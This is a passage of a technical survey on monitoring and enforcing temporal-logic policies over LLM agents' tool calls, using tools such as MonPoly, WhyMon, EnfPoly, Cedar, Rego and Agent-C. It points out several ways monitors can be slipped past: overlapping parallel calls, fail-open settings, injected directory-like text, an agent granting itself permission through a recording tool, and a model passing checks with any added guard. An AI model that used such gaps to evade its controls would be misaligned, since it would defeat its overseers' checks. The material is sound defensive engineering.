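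WhyMon is about 4,500 lines of unverified OCaml. Its developers verified a separate program that checks the proofs WhyMon produces, whereas Schneider and Traytel proved the VeriMon monitor itself correct. Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues published the checker in *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2024), and in 2025 they extended it to regular expressions over time. A bug in WhyMon can still produce a wrong proof, but a user who turns on the checker will find out.

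Lima and colleagues ran WhyMon on a log of around five million time points from a Nokia study that collected data from mobile phones. The rule was that data deleted from one database must disappear from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds, and MonPoly took 1 minute and 10 seconds on an equivalent formula that they had adjusted to fit MonPoly's restrictions. MonPoly was about 15 times as fast, but it printed only the violating valuations, while WhyMon produced a proof for every valuation at every time point.

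A harder formula slowed WhyMon much more. In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel searched login records for stolen accounts by looking for users who suddenly appeared in another country. WhyMon found a user who logged in from Norway and, minutes later, from Romania, a case labeled as a takeover in the data set. It took 48 minutes to process the first 51 minutes of the trace. In the excerpt around the takeover, 72 time points cover four and a half minutes. At that density, WhyMon spent more than three seconds on each login attempt, so an agent waiting for the verdict would be noticeably delayed.

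### What the author gains and what it costs

The allowlist rule shows the gain most clearly. A violation is most naturally written as send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[0,3600] listed(a). MonPoly can monitor this formula only after a rewriting that delays the verdict by about an hour. WhyMon accepts it as written and can give the verdict when the email is sent, because the formula refers only to the past.

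Storing infinite sets also helps with the whole-batch rule, because the monitor can keep the infinite answer for an empty batch under ONCE and combine it with send(a) later. It can also check whether Bob belongs to that answer, which RC2SQL cannot do.

However, nobody warns the author about the empty batch. After a single time point without a batch, the formula

send(a) AND ONCE FORALL f. (batch(f) IMPLIES shared(a, f))

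reports every email as a breach, whoever receives it. Likewise, an author who forgets send(a) in the running violation form gets a monitor that reports nearly every string at every time point.

WhyMon's proofs can make up for part of this loss. While developing the login rule, Lima and colleagues noticed that one condition was true at many time points only because the user had made no login attempt there. The proofs showed the missing attempts, and the team replaced the condition with the one they had intended. Unlike MonPoly's check, which needs only the formula, this check needs a person to look at example runs.

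An infinite answer is also hard to act on. Suppose a developer leaves m free in the rule about managers and nobody approves the report "budget". WhyMon can describe the violations as "budget" with any m, which is accurate and suggests the mistake. But a program that needs a list of offenders' names can't use "any m". It needs a way to test individual values, or a formula with a guard.

The measured times don't show how much this freedom slows monitors in general, because DejaVu and WhyMon ran on different machines, with different rules and logs, and WhyMon's times include constructing proofs. Ordinary tables are enough for a rule about sends, where send(a) supplies the guard. Lima and colleagues recommend searching the large log with a faster monitor, such as MonPoly, and using WhyMon to explain short fragments of it.

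## Checking a single pending call

Agent systems often check a rule only when the agent proposes a tool call, and they hold the call until the check is complete. The pending call already contains its recipient, so if the agent proposes send(bob), the system only needs to check whether NOT ONCE mentioned(bob) is true. This takes one lookup among the mentioned addresses and doesn't require a table for NOT ONCE mentioned(a).

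This suggests that guards and safe-range formulas matter only to people who search whole logs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every breach of a rule is a call that the agent should not have made.
2. The system checks each call before carrying it out and knows the whole history up to that moment.
3. The call gives a value to every variable in the rule.
4. A formula whose variables all have values is simply true or false, so the monitor never has to store the values that satisfy it.

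If all four claims hold, a rule's author can put NOT wherever it is convenient.

### What the call supplies

For the running rule, they do hold. The system finds no mention of Bob's address and blocks the email.

The system evaluates the rule only when a send is pending, so send(a) still restricts a from outside the formula. The check is the usual antijoin with a single row on the left, and it needs the same stored table of mentioned addresses as before.

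Sometimes the call gives a value to the wrong variable. If an agent sends mail through a shell, the call contains a command line, and a program has to extract the address before anyone can look it up.

The history can also be incomplete. InfoQ (2026) points out that agents issue tool calls in parallel, so a policy that is correct for calls in sequence can fail when they overlap. Suppose the agent may send only one email to each address, and it proposes two emails to Ann at once. If the system checks each against a log that contains neither, both pass. To prevent this, the system has to check the calls one at a time and record each approved call before it checks the next.

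### Variables that the call leaves open

Take the rule that the agent may delete a file only after everyone has a copy. With shared(p, f) for "the agent has shared f with p, now or earlier", the violation form is

delete(f) AND EXISTS p. NOT shared(p, f).

The pending call delete(plan) supplies the file, which leaves EXISTS p. NOT shared(p, plan). This formula has no free variables, so it is true or false, but the call doesn't specify which values p ranges over. If p ranges over all strings, some string always lacks a copy, so the system blocks every deletion. Evaluating over the active domain also blocks the deletion, because the file name "plan" is then one of the values of p, and the file isn't shared with its own name.

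The rule's author meant everyone on the team. If the recorder writes member(p) into every time point for each team member, the condition becomes

EXISTS p. (member(p) AND NOT shared(p, plan)).

Now p has a guard. If the team consists of Ann and Bob and only Ann has the file, the system blocks the deletion because Bob does not have it. A pending call replaces the guard only for the variables it fills in, so a variable that the rule quantifies still needs a guard, just as it does in a log search.

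### Duties to act

Claim 1 fails for rules that require an action. If the agent must write to every mentioned address within an hour, the violation form is

mentioned(a) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,3600] send(a).

MonPoly can monitor this formula, but a system that checks only pending calls would miss the breach, because the agent never proposed the email and so there is no call to check.

When a duty only has to be fulfilled eventually, agent systems usually wait until the session ends to decide whether it was violated. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps an unmet duty open as long as a later action could still fulfill it, and counts it as failed if the session ends first. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks the proposed call against the rules that a partial trace can already violate, and evaluates "must eventually happen" rules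 after the run finishes.

### Cedar: no quantifiers

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which the argument from pending calls works for every policy. A Cedar policy has only four variables: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource and the context. Each request fills in all four. The grammar has no quantifiers, so a policy cannot introduce other variables.

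Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can evaluate Cedar policies before each tool call. It puts the call's arguments into context.input, and a function written by the developer can add further facts to context.session. If that function supplies a set called "mentioned", the running rule reads

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.session.mentioned.contains(context.input.to) };
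```

The policy contains no negation because Cedar denies every request that no policy permits. It also contains no history, so the developer's code has to read the user's messages, extract the addresses and keep the set current. If this code also collects addresses from web pages the agent has read, Cedar will permit emails to those addresses.

A developer could instead write the rule as a prohibition, with "forbid" and "unless", but this is riskier if the set is missing. According to Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023), a proposal for extending the language, the authorizer ignores a policy whose evaluation causes an error. Ignoring a prohibition may let the email through, whereas ignoring a permission blocks it. Strands Agents avoids this by denying the call after any evaluation error, but it also offers a setting that lets calls proceed when the developer's function fails.

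Cedar can express some rules with "every" by comparing two sets. AWS's *Built-in operators for Verified Access policies* defines containsAll as an operator that tests whether one set contains all the elements of another. If the host program supplies the team's members as `members` and the people who have the file as `holders`, `holders.containsAll(members)` expresses the deletion rule. The list of members is again the guard, but it now comes from the host.

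Cedar cannot express some other conditions. The proposal's example is a policy that requires every port number in a request to be at least 8000, when the set of port numbers varies from request to request. Cedar's developers accepted the new operators in November 2023 but rejected them in May 2024, because Cedar's analysis tools could not handle them without further restrictions. These tools can prove, for example, that two sets of policies permit the same requests. Infinite answers were not the problem, since the sets are finite.

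Not every Cedar host lets the developer add a list. In AWS's agent service AgentCore, a policy can read the call's arguments but not context fields defined by the developer, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. For rules about the past, the service has a separate language, Dogwood, which AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes as compatible with Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that an author puts conditions on the session's history in a "when temporal" block, and the policy engine records the events. The running rule would still need those events to include the user's mentions. InfoQ reports that evaluation can take longer as the log grows and that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions.

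### Rego: an error for unbound variables

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. It derives from Datalog, a query language in which rules define new tables from old ones, and unlike Cedar it lets authors introduce variables. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* requires that a variable in a negated expression also appear in a non-negated one in the same rule. The running rule for an email with several recipients satisfies this requirement:

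```
deny contains a if {
    some a in input.recipients
    not a in input.mentioned
}
```

The line with "some" is the guard. Without it, OPA rejects the rule with the message "var a is unsafe", just as MonPoly rejects NOT ONCE mentioned(a). The order of the two lines doesn't matter, because OPA moves negated expressions after the ones that supply their values. This makes OPA more convenient than VeriMon, which requires the guard to come first.

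If each email has exactly one recipient, the author can do without the variable:

```
deny if not input.to in input.mentioned
```

Here input.to stands for one value from the pending call, so the rule doesn't need to restrict it. As in Cedar, the list of mentioned addresses has to come from outside the rule. The application sends it with the query or stores it in OPA beforehand.

Rego's version of "for all" also has a built-in guard. An author who uses the keyword "every" must name a collection, as in "every p in input.members". As with the empty batch of files, a statement about every member of an empty collection is true.

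OPA checks for unsafe variables before it receives any data, so the check cannot detect whether a named collection exists. Open Policy Agent's *rego_unsafe_var_error* gives the example of the misspelled reference input.usrname, which the compiler accepts. In the first version of the running rule, if input.recipients is misspelled as input.recipient, the variable a gets no values and the rule lets every email pass. A schema, which describes the expected input, lets the compiler catch such mistakes.

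### Agent-C: a solver instead of tables

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is generating it. Agent-C keeps a trace of all tool calls and their outputs, so rules can refer to the past directly. In its language, the rule that the agent may send only to addresses from an earlier lookup could read

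```
before(send(to=a), True, f:find_contact(name=.*), output(f) == a)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic: for every position in the trace with a call send(a), there is an earlier position with a lookup that returned a. The quantifiers range over positions, and each position supplies the arguments of its own call. Every address variable therefore belongs to a tool call, which serves as its guard.

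The running rule is harder to write because a user's message is not a tool call. Agent-C handles such facts with a state function, which a tool's developer writes to read the tool's stored data. The email tool could store the mentioned addresses, and the rule would require state(address_mentioned(a)) == true. A developer might instead add a tool that records mentions, but a model that can call that tool can give itself permission to write to anyone.

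When the model has generated all the arguments of a call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace. It then uses Z3, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, to check whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. If the rules require an earlier lookup that is missing from the trace, no continuation can satisfy them, so Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model generate another. It can return an open-weight model to the point just before the tool's name, but it has to prompt again when using commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

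An unfulfilled duty doesn't block a call, because a later call may fulfill it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C runs the same Z3 check on a trace that ends at that point. If a required call is missing, Agent-C doesn't make the call but ends the session with a special error marker.

Agent-C's solver, Z3, works on formulas, so Agent-C needs no finite table for each part. But the general question is undecidable, and Z3 may fail to find an answer. Agent-C lets a call through only if Z3 finds that a compliant continuation exists, so it also blocks the call when Z3 finds no answer.

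### Evaluating a rule and enforcing it

Blocking a call works only if the system can prevent the breach. It can stop an email, but it can't stop a user from pasting a password into the chat, even though a monitor can easily detect one. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) works out which MFOTL rules a program can enforce. It divides events into three kinds. An enforcer can prevent suppressable events, such as a pending send, and produce causable events, such as a notice to an administrator. It can only observe all other events, such as a user's message.

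A rule is enforceable if, whatever events occur at each time point, the enforcer can keep the trace compliant by removing suppressable events, adding causable ones, or both. Every enforceable rule is a safety property, but some safety properties are not enforceable. In the paper's example, an enforcer controls doors that people can knock on. "Nobody ever knocks" is a safety property, but the enforcer can't prevent people from knocking.

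The theory covers rules of the form ALWAYS P in which P has no free variables and never depends on future events. No algorithm can decide for every such rule whether it is enforceable if some suppressable event has at least two arguments and some event can only be observed. An email with a recipient and a text meets the first condition, and a user's message meets the second.

As with domain independence, there is a syntactic class that a program can recognize and that loses no expressive power. The class describes violations, and its formulas have one of these forms, where V and W are themselves in the class and P is any formula:

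- FALSE
- a suppressable event
- NOT before a causable event
- V AND P
- V OR W
- EXISTS x. V

Hublet and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to ALWAYS NOT V, where V is in the class, has no free variables and doesn't depend on the future. The running rule qualifies as it stands, because its violation form with the quantifier restored is EXISTS a. (send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)) and send is suppressable. Other rules may first need rewriting into this form by hand.

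Hublet and colleagues also use the word "guard" for the suppressable event or the negated causable one. Their guard gives the enforcer something to change, while a guard in the sense used so far supplies values for a variable. The event send(a) does both. The observable event mentioned(a) supplies values but gives the enforcer no control, and NOT notify(a) does the reverse. Rules can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In these examples, the enforcer can suppress only send and delete and cannot cause anything:

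| Violation form | Finite table for every part | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| EXISTS a. (send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)) | yes | yes |
| EXISTS f. (delete(f) AND EXISTS p. NOT shared(p, f)) | no | yes, by blocking every deletion |
| EXISTS x. pasted_password(x) | yes | no |
| EXISTS a. NOT ONCE mentioned(a) | no | no |

### How EnfPoly repairs a time point

EnfPoly, the tool that Hublet and colleagues built on MonPoly, handles enforceable rules only if the violation form is also monitorable. Without this restriction, an enforcer might have to cause infinitely many events. For example, if notify is causable, EXISTS a. NOT notify(a) is in the syntactic class, and an enforcer could in theory prevent the violation, but only by causing notify(a) for every string a. In a monitorable formula, all the values come from recorded events or constants, so the enforcer only ever has to cause finitely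 many events.

At each time point, EnfPoly evaluates the violation form with MonPoly's table algorithm. If the form is true, it makes it false in the following way:

1. It suppresses a suppressable event that makes the form true, and causes a causable event whose absence makes it true.
2. For V AND P, it only has to make V false.
3. For V OR W and for EXISTS x. V, it repairs every alternative that is true and then evaluates the formula again.

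The last step needs the second look because one repair can create a new violation. Suppose that the agent must not write to Bob, and that an administrator must get a notice at every time point without an email to Bob:

send(bob) OR (NOT notify(admin) AND NOT send(bob))

If send(bob) is pending, only the left side is true, so EnfPoly suppresses the email. This makes the right side true, and EnfPoly causes the notice. No event is both suppressable and causable, so EnfPoly never undoes an earlier repair and the process always ends. If an event C were both suppressable and causable, the formula C OR NOT C would make the procedure suppress and cause C forever.

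Hublet and colleagues prove that the resulting trace always complies with the rule and that EnfPoly leaves compliant traces unchanged. They also compared EnfPoly with a simpler method that uses plain MonPoly and saves its state before each time point. If MonPoly then finds a violation, the method restores the state and reads the time point again without the suppressable events. This method works only if the rule needs no causable events. On random formulas and traces, EnfPoly was 4 to 20 times as fast, mainly because it didn't have to save and load the state. EnfPoly took at most 50% longer than monitoring alone, and on average less than 0.1 milliseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to propose a call.

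EnfPoly can also enforce some duties to act. If confirm is causable and the agent must confirm each mentioned address within an hour, the violation form can look backwards:

EXISTS a. (NOT confirm(a) AND (NOT confirm(a) SINCE[3600,*] mentioned(a)))

Here * means the interval has no upper limit. EnfPoly causes a confirmation once an hour has passed without one, but only when the trace reaches a new time point. If the agent is idle and the next event arrives three hours later, EnfPoly doesn't cause the confirmation until then.

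Later work by Hublet, Lima, Basin, Krstić and Traytel addresses this delay. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024) introduces WhyEnf, an enforcer that can act when a deadline arrives, without waiting for an event from the system. The same group's *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) presents a faster tool, EnfGuard. An enforcer for an agent can still only take actions that a program can carry out by itself. It can send a standard confirmation on time, but it can at most remind the agent to write a useful answer to the user's question.

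## Turning rules written in English into monitorable formulas

Most rules for agents start as English sentences in a company manual or in an instruction file that the agent reads. A developer can turn such a sentence into a monitorable formula in six steps:

1. Name the events. For everything that the sentence refers to, choose a record that shows it happened and list the data in that record.
2. Write the rule as ALWAYS FORALL, with the action before IMPLIES and its condition after it.
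3. Negate the rule and drop the outer ALWAYS and FORALL. This gives the violation form.
4. Push the negation inwards past every FORALL and IMPLIES.
5. Find a guard for each variable. A variable under a NOT needs its guard on the left of the same AND NOT.
6. If a variable has no guard, keep its quantifier inside the negation, add a guard, or have the recorder log a further event.

MonPoly's -check option then shows whether the resulting formula is monitorable, but not whether it still matches the English. Each formula below therefore comes with a short trace whose correct answer is easy to see.

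Identifying the events a rule refers to often takes the most knowledge. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. They found 1,127 policies that a program could check against files or system events, but only 26.4% gave every command, path and pattern the program would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests. Of the policies that depended on several events, 95% required knowledge of the project or the current task.

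### Rule 1: values from the user or a tool

"Use only argument values that came from the user or from a tool result." Three events are enough for this rule: arg(v) for each value that the agent passes to a tool, typed(v) for each value in a user message, and result(t, v) for each value v that a tool t returns. If the developer puts both v and t into the outer FORALL, the violation form is

arg(v) AND NOT ((ONCE typed(v)) OR (ONCE result(t, v))).

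A monitor rejects this formula. The event arg(v) guards v, but nothing guards t, and the two sides of the OR have different free variables. The answer can also be infinite. If the tool "search" returned Bob's address and the agent uses it, the formula is true of Bob's address with every value of t except "search". The rule doesn't depend on which tool returned the value, so the quantifier for t belongs inside the negation:

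arg(v) AND NOT ((ONCE typed(v)) OR (ONCE EXISTS t. result(t, v)))

The monitor accepts this version. It can be tested on a trace with result(search, bob), arg(bob) and arg(carl) at successive time points. The only answer should be Carl's address, at the last time point.

Here it is better not to push the negation past the OR. That would give

arg(v) AND ((NOT ONCE typed(v)) AND (NOT ONCE EXISTS t. result(t, v))),

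which has the same meaning, but the outer parentheses now contain two negations and no guard. Removing them repairs the formula, because MonPoly groups a chain of ANDs from the left and arg(v) then guards both negations. The inner parentheses have to stay, because MonPoly would otherwise apply the first ONCE to everything after it.

Some agent systems use narrower versions of this rule. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a money transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. Elkoussy and Perez check that every identifier, file path and number in an agent's final answer occurred in some tool output. The quantifiers in their rules range only over finite lists that a program extracts from the trace, so a rule writer cannot forget the guard.

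The rule's usefulness depends on the choice of events. If the agent adds up two prices, the sum came from neither the user nor a tool, so the monitor reports it. A developer can avoid this by logging arg(v) only for addresses, account numbers and other values that an agent should never compute. The monitor may also accept a value it should reject, because an attacker's email may contain text that looks like a directory entry. Kekatos and colleagues therefore suggest trusting a value only if it comes from the response to a lookup that the agent made.

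### Rule 2: attachments and their recipients

"Send a message only if a reviewer has cleared every attachment for its recipient." The events are send(m, r) for a message m to a recipient r, attached(m, f) for each file f in the message, and cleared(f, r). In *Maris*, the program that turns agent actions into events already splits a list into one event per item, which is what attached(m, f) requires. The rule contains a second "for all" inside the first:

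ALWAYS FORALL m, r. (send(m, r) IMPLIES FORALL f. (attached(m, f) IMPLIES ONCE cleared(f, r)))

Negating it turns the inner FORALL into EXISTS:

send(m, r) AND EXISTS f. (attached(m, f) AND NOT ONCE cleared(f, r))

In words, the agent sends a message with at least one file that nobody has cleared for the recipient. The whole formula has a finite answer, but the part in parentheses has an infinite one, because attached(m, f) doesn't restrict r. The guard send(m, r) is on the wrong side of the quantifier. Since send(m, r) does not contain f, the developer can move it inside:

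EXISTS f. (send(m, r) AND attached(m, f) AND NOT ONCE cleared(f, r))

Now each variable has a guard, and the monitor accepts the formula. Dropping EXISTS f as well makes the monitor name the uncleared file.

A good test has cleared(plan, ann) at one time point, then send(m1, bob) and attached(m1, plan) together at the next. The monitor should report m1 as a violation, because the plan was cleared for Ann and the message went to Bob. If the developer had logged only cleared(f), without the recipient, the monitor would report nothing.

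Such mix-ups are easy to make when a rule links several values. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds agents to written procedures, and uses a travel manual as its example. An agent must check the distance before it books a trip, and a check for Toronto to Chicago must not count for Toronto to Montreal. If the formula left out the two cities, a short distance on one route would also forbid flights on every other route.

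### Rule 3: withdrawn addresses

"After the user withdraws an address, do not use it until the user mentions it again." The word "until" suggests a formula about the future:

ALWAYS FORALL a. (withdrawn(a) IMPLIES (NOT send(a) UNTIL mentioned(a)))

MonPoly rejects its violation form because UNTIL has no upper time limit. Adding a limit would not help, because the formula has the wrong meaning as well. P UNTIL Q requires Q to happen, so if the user withdraws an address and never returns to it, the formula counts a breach even though the agent never used the address. Anand and colleagues use a "weak until" for such rules, which also holds if the second event never comes. MonPoly's language has no such operator, but a formula that looks back from the send does the same job:

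send(a) AND (NOT mentioned(a) SINCE withdrawn(a))

A send is a breach if the user has withdrawn the address and has not mentioned it since. The monitor accepts the formula for this rule because withdrawn(a) supplies a set of candidate addresses and NOT mentioned(a) can only remove addresses from that set. To test the formula, we can run the monitor on withdrawn(ann) followed by send(ann), where it should report Ann's address. If mentioned(ann) comes between those two events, it should report nothing.

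This formula does not catch a send to an address that the user never mentioned or withdrew, so the developer still needs the running rule.

SINCE is also the right operator for many rules whose English contains no "since". As Zheng and colleagues point out, "run tests before committing" means that the tests must have run after the latest edit. The obvious violation form, commit() AND NOT ONCE tests_passed(), lets an agent test once in the morning and then commit untested changes all day. A stricter version is

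commit() AND NOT (NOT edit() SINCE tests_passed()).

On a trace with tests_passed(), edit() and commit(), the monitor reports the commit with the stricter version and nothing with the obvious one.

### Rule 4: answers within a day

"Answer everyone who asked within a day" is ambiguous, because the day could limit the answers or the questions. If it limits the answers, the violation form is

asked(p) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,1d] answered(p),

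where MonPoly reads 1d as one day. The first attempt is already monitorable, since asked(p) guards p and EVENTUALLY has an upper limit. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) likewise reports no rejections for its simple rules about requests and responses, but it warns that when MonPoly does reject a formula, the cause can be hard to find.

The difficulty with this rule is the delay. Take this trace, with times in seconds:

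| Time-stamp | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | asked(ann) |
| 3,600 | asked(bob) |
| 7,200 | answered(ann) |

Bob's question is the only breach, and his deadline is at 90,000 seconds. A live monitor can report the breach only after reading an event with a later time-stamp. If the log ends after the third event, MonPoly by default reports the breach at once. Agent sessions rarely last a day, so the recorder would have to join several sessions into one trace.

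A developer might prefer a formula that looks back:

NOT answered(p) SINCE[86401,*) asked(p)

This formula is also monitorable. At each time point, it lists every person still waiting for an answer after more than a day, which makes it useful for reminders. But it misses a late answer if no event falls between the deadline and the answer.

Under both formulas, one answer counts for all of Bob's earlier questions. If each question needs its own answer, the events must include a question number, as in asked(p, q) and answered(p, q).

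*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates an agent's plan into a model of its possible tool calls and checks temporal rules on that model before the agent makes its first call. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket that it creates. The check can't measure how long the agent will take. Its formulas also have no variables, so the rule counts as satisfied if a plan creates two tickets and then resolves only one.

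### Rule 5: an allowlist at every step

"Send only to addresses that have been on the allowlist at every step so far." Suppose that the recorder writes the current list into every time point as events allowed(a). The direct violation form is send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS allowed(a), which MonPoly turns into

send(a) AND ONCE NOT allowed(a).

As with the one-hour allowlist rule, the NOT inside ONCE has no guard. The version with SINCE from the discussion of rewriting avoids the problem:

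send(a) AND NOT (allowed(a) SINCE (allowed(a) AND NOT PREV TRUE))

To show that the two versions agree, we fix an address a and number the time points from 0 to i, the present one. As before, NOT PREV TRUE holds only at time point 0.

Suppose first that the SINCE part is true at i. By the definition of SINCE, its right side holds at some time point j, and allowed(a) holds at every later time point up to i. The right side contains NOT PREV TRUE, so j is 0. It also contains allowed(a), so the address was on the list at time point 0. The address was therefore on the list at all time points from 0 to i, which is the definition of PAST ALWAYS allowed(a).

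Conversely, if the address was on the list at all these time points, then j = 0 satisfies both sides of SINCE. This also holds for i = 0, where there are no later time points to check. The two conditions therefore hold for the same addresses at every time point, so replacing one with the other cannot change the answer.

The following trace removes Bob from the list and puts him back before the agent writes to him:

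| Time point | allowed | send | Stored table for SINCE | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ann, bob | none | ann, bob | none |
| 1 | ann | none | ann | none |
| 2 | ann, bob | bob | ann | bob |

After time point 0, the stored table can only shrink.

If the recorder writes the list only when it changes, the formula goes wrong, because the list appears to be empty at every time point in between. The developer can then log added(a) and removed(a) instead, with the initial list as added events at time point 0:

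send(a) AND NOT (NOT removed(a) SINCE (added(a) AND NOT PREV TRUE))

### Rule 6: a list of forbidden addresses

"List everyone the agent may not write to" is a request for information. Under the running rule, the formula would be NOT ONCE mentioned(a), whose answer is infinite, so no equivalent formula is monitorable. The developer has to find out what the person needs the list for. Suppose that the user mentions Ann, that the agent then writes to Bob, and that the company directory, which the recorder writes into every time point, contains Ann and Carl. After the second event, three related questions have these answers:

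| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom is the agent writing to without permission? | send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) | bob |
| Which colleagues may it not write to? | directory(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) | carl |
| Whom may it write to? | ONCE mentioned(a) | ann |

To enforce the rule, the developer needs the first row's check on sends. The list of colleagues may be useful on a settings page, but it leaves out Bob, the only person the agent wrongly contacted.

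### Mistakes that a monitor accepts

An added guard can remove exactly the cases that matter. In rule 5, a developer might try to repair ONCE NOT allowed(a) by adding a guard inside ONCE:

send(a) AND ONCE ((ONCE allowed(a)) AND NOT allowed(a))

The formula is monitorable, and it gives the right answer on the trace with Bob. But the new guard limits the check to addresses that had been on the list at some time, so the monitor reports nothing if the agent writes to Dora, who was never on it. Adding a guard preserves the meaning only if the guard holds in every case that the original formula matches. The event send(m, r) in rule 2 meets this condition because the formula already required it outside the quantifier.

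If two candidate formulas V and W are both monitorable and have the same free variables, the developer can also monitor their difference:

(V AND NOT W) OR (W AND NOT V)

Each row in the difference between the two formulas is a case they treat differently. On a log with an email to Dora, the difference between the SINCE version and the faulty one would contain Dora's address. If the log contains no such email, the method finds nothing.

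**Events at the same time point** can cause errors, depending on how the recorder groups them. Suppose the agent invents the account number 77 and passes it to a tool, which replies "no account 77". If the recorder puts the call and the reply into one time point, the number counts as coming from a tool result, and rule 1 permits it. Replacing ONCE with PREV ONCE catches the first call but not a retry, because the first call's error message then supplies the number. Logging result(t, v) only for successful calls is safer. AWS logs the two kinds of reply separately, as "response" and "error" events.

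A message such as "don't use bob@example.com any more" both withdraws an address and mentions it. Under the formula for rule 3, the address is then no longer permitted, because SINCE checks its left side only at time points after the one where its right side holds. For the same reason, the address stays permitted under the violation form with revoked addresses from the discussion of MonPoly's tables, which contains NOT revoked(a) SINCE mentioned(a). If the recorder splits the message into two time points and puts the mention second, the address is permitted under both formulas.

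A rule can forbid the action it is supposed to limit. To enforce a one-minute pause between transfers, a developer might write the violation form transfer() AND ONCE[0,60] transfer(). Since ONCE includes the present time point, every transfer is a breach, even the first. AWS warns of the same problem in its policy language and avoids it by looking only for completed transfers, which excludes the pending one. In MonPoly, PREV ONCE[0,60] transfer() also excludes the current transfer, but it measures the minute from the previous time point, so it can include transfers that are more than a minute old. ONCE[1,60] transfer() works if time-stamps are in whole seconds and there is at most one transfer per second.

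**Vacuous truth** can hide a broken recorder. Under rule 2, the agent may send any message without attachments, which is reasonable. But if an update to the email tool renames the field for attachments and the recorder stops producing attached(m, f), all messages appear to have no attachments and the monitor never reports a breach. If the recorder can tell from another field that a message has files, it can log has_files(m), and a second formula can check the first event against it:

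send(m, r) AND has_files(m) AND NOT EXISTS f. attached(m, f)

Every rule needs at least one test trace that contains a breach, because a formula that is never true passes every test on compliant runs.

### Translation by language models

Language models can also write the formulas. AWS lets customers create a temporal policy by describing it in English. The published studies measure two kinds of failure: output that a program cannot use, and usable output with the wrong meaning.

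Nikolaou and colleagues measured the first kind. They gave four models the user requests from 97 test tasks and a list of permitted names, and had them write formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can distinguish between the possible continuations of a plan. A formula was invalid if it had a syntax error or used a name not on the list.

| Method | Valid formulas | Share invalid | Tasks with only valid formulas |
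|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 182 of 655 | 72% | 12 of 97 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 574 of 612 | 6% | 79 of 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 493 of 494 | 0.2% | 96 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 551 of 554 | 0.5% | 94 of 97 |
| Templates, filled in by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 182 of 182 | 0% | 97 of 97 |

Invented names caused far more failures than syntax errors did. In the last row, the model only chose from ten templates, such as "b only after a", and named the tools. An ordinary program then checked the names and wrote the CTL formula. All four models date from 2025, so current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

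With the templates, every formula was valid, but the model identified exactly the right set of required actions for only 85 of the 97 tasks (87.6%). This measure is lenient because it ignores the order of the actions. In another test on 20 selected cases, the extracted formulas blocked all 20 faulty plans and accepted all 20 correct ones.

Zheng and colleagues also found that translated rules can be valid without being correct. An agent with GPT-5.5 translated 607 English policies into ActPlane's rule language, reading the project's files to find the right commands and paths. The compiler accepted all 607, two of them only after a retry, and each translation cost about three cents. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 translated 38 of these policies, and they tested the rules on 190 short agent runs. The rules detected 77.2% of the violations but also led to 18 wrong interventions in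 compliant runs, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. After the translating agent saw the violations the system had failed to resolve and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%.

Studies of linear temporal logic (LTL) support this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that more than 90% of LTL formulas are syntactically valid but fewer have the correct meaning. It warns that checking an unsafe plan against a wrong formula can return "no violation found". *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas and found that longer and more deeply nested rules are harder to translate. Some of the apparent errors came from the English descriptions. After people rewrote 29.3% of the descriptions, the average success rate rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

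These rates are little help in estimating how often models omit guards. LTL and CTL formulas have no variables that range over addresses or files, so a model cannot leave such a variable unrestricted. Variables also make it harder to grade a translation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) counts an LTL formula as correct if the program Spot confirms that it is equivalent to a reference formula. No program can do this for all formulas with quantifiers over data, because it would also have to decide whether a formula is equivalent to FALSE. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that this is impossible.

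Formulas can still be tested on traces, and Anand and colleagues automate this. One model translates the manual into formulas. A second model generates traces from the same manual and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the formulas' verdicts with the labels. Where they differ, the first model revises the formulas or flags a label as wrong, and a third model resolves any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues note that final agreement doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement. Both models may, for instance, misinterpret "within a day" in the same way.

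A developer who uses a model to write MFOTL can run -check on each formula and return MonPoly's error message to the model. This loop is risky without test traces, because the model can pass the check by adding any guard that makes the formula monitorable. The faulty formula for rule 5 would pass, and only a trace with an email to someone like Dora would expose the fault.

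## What trials on recorded agent runs found

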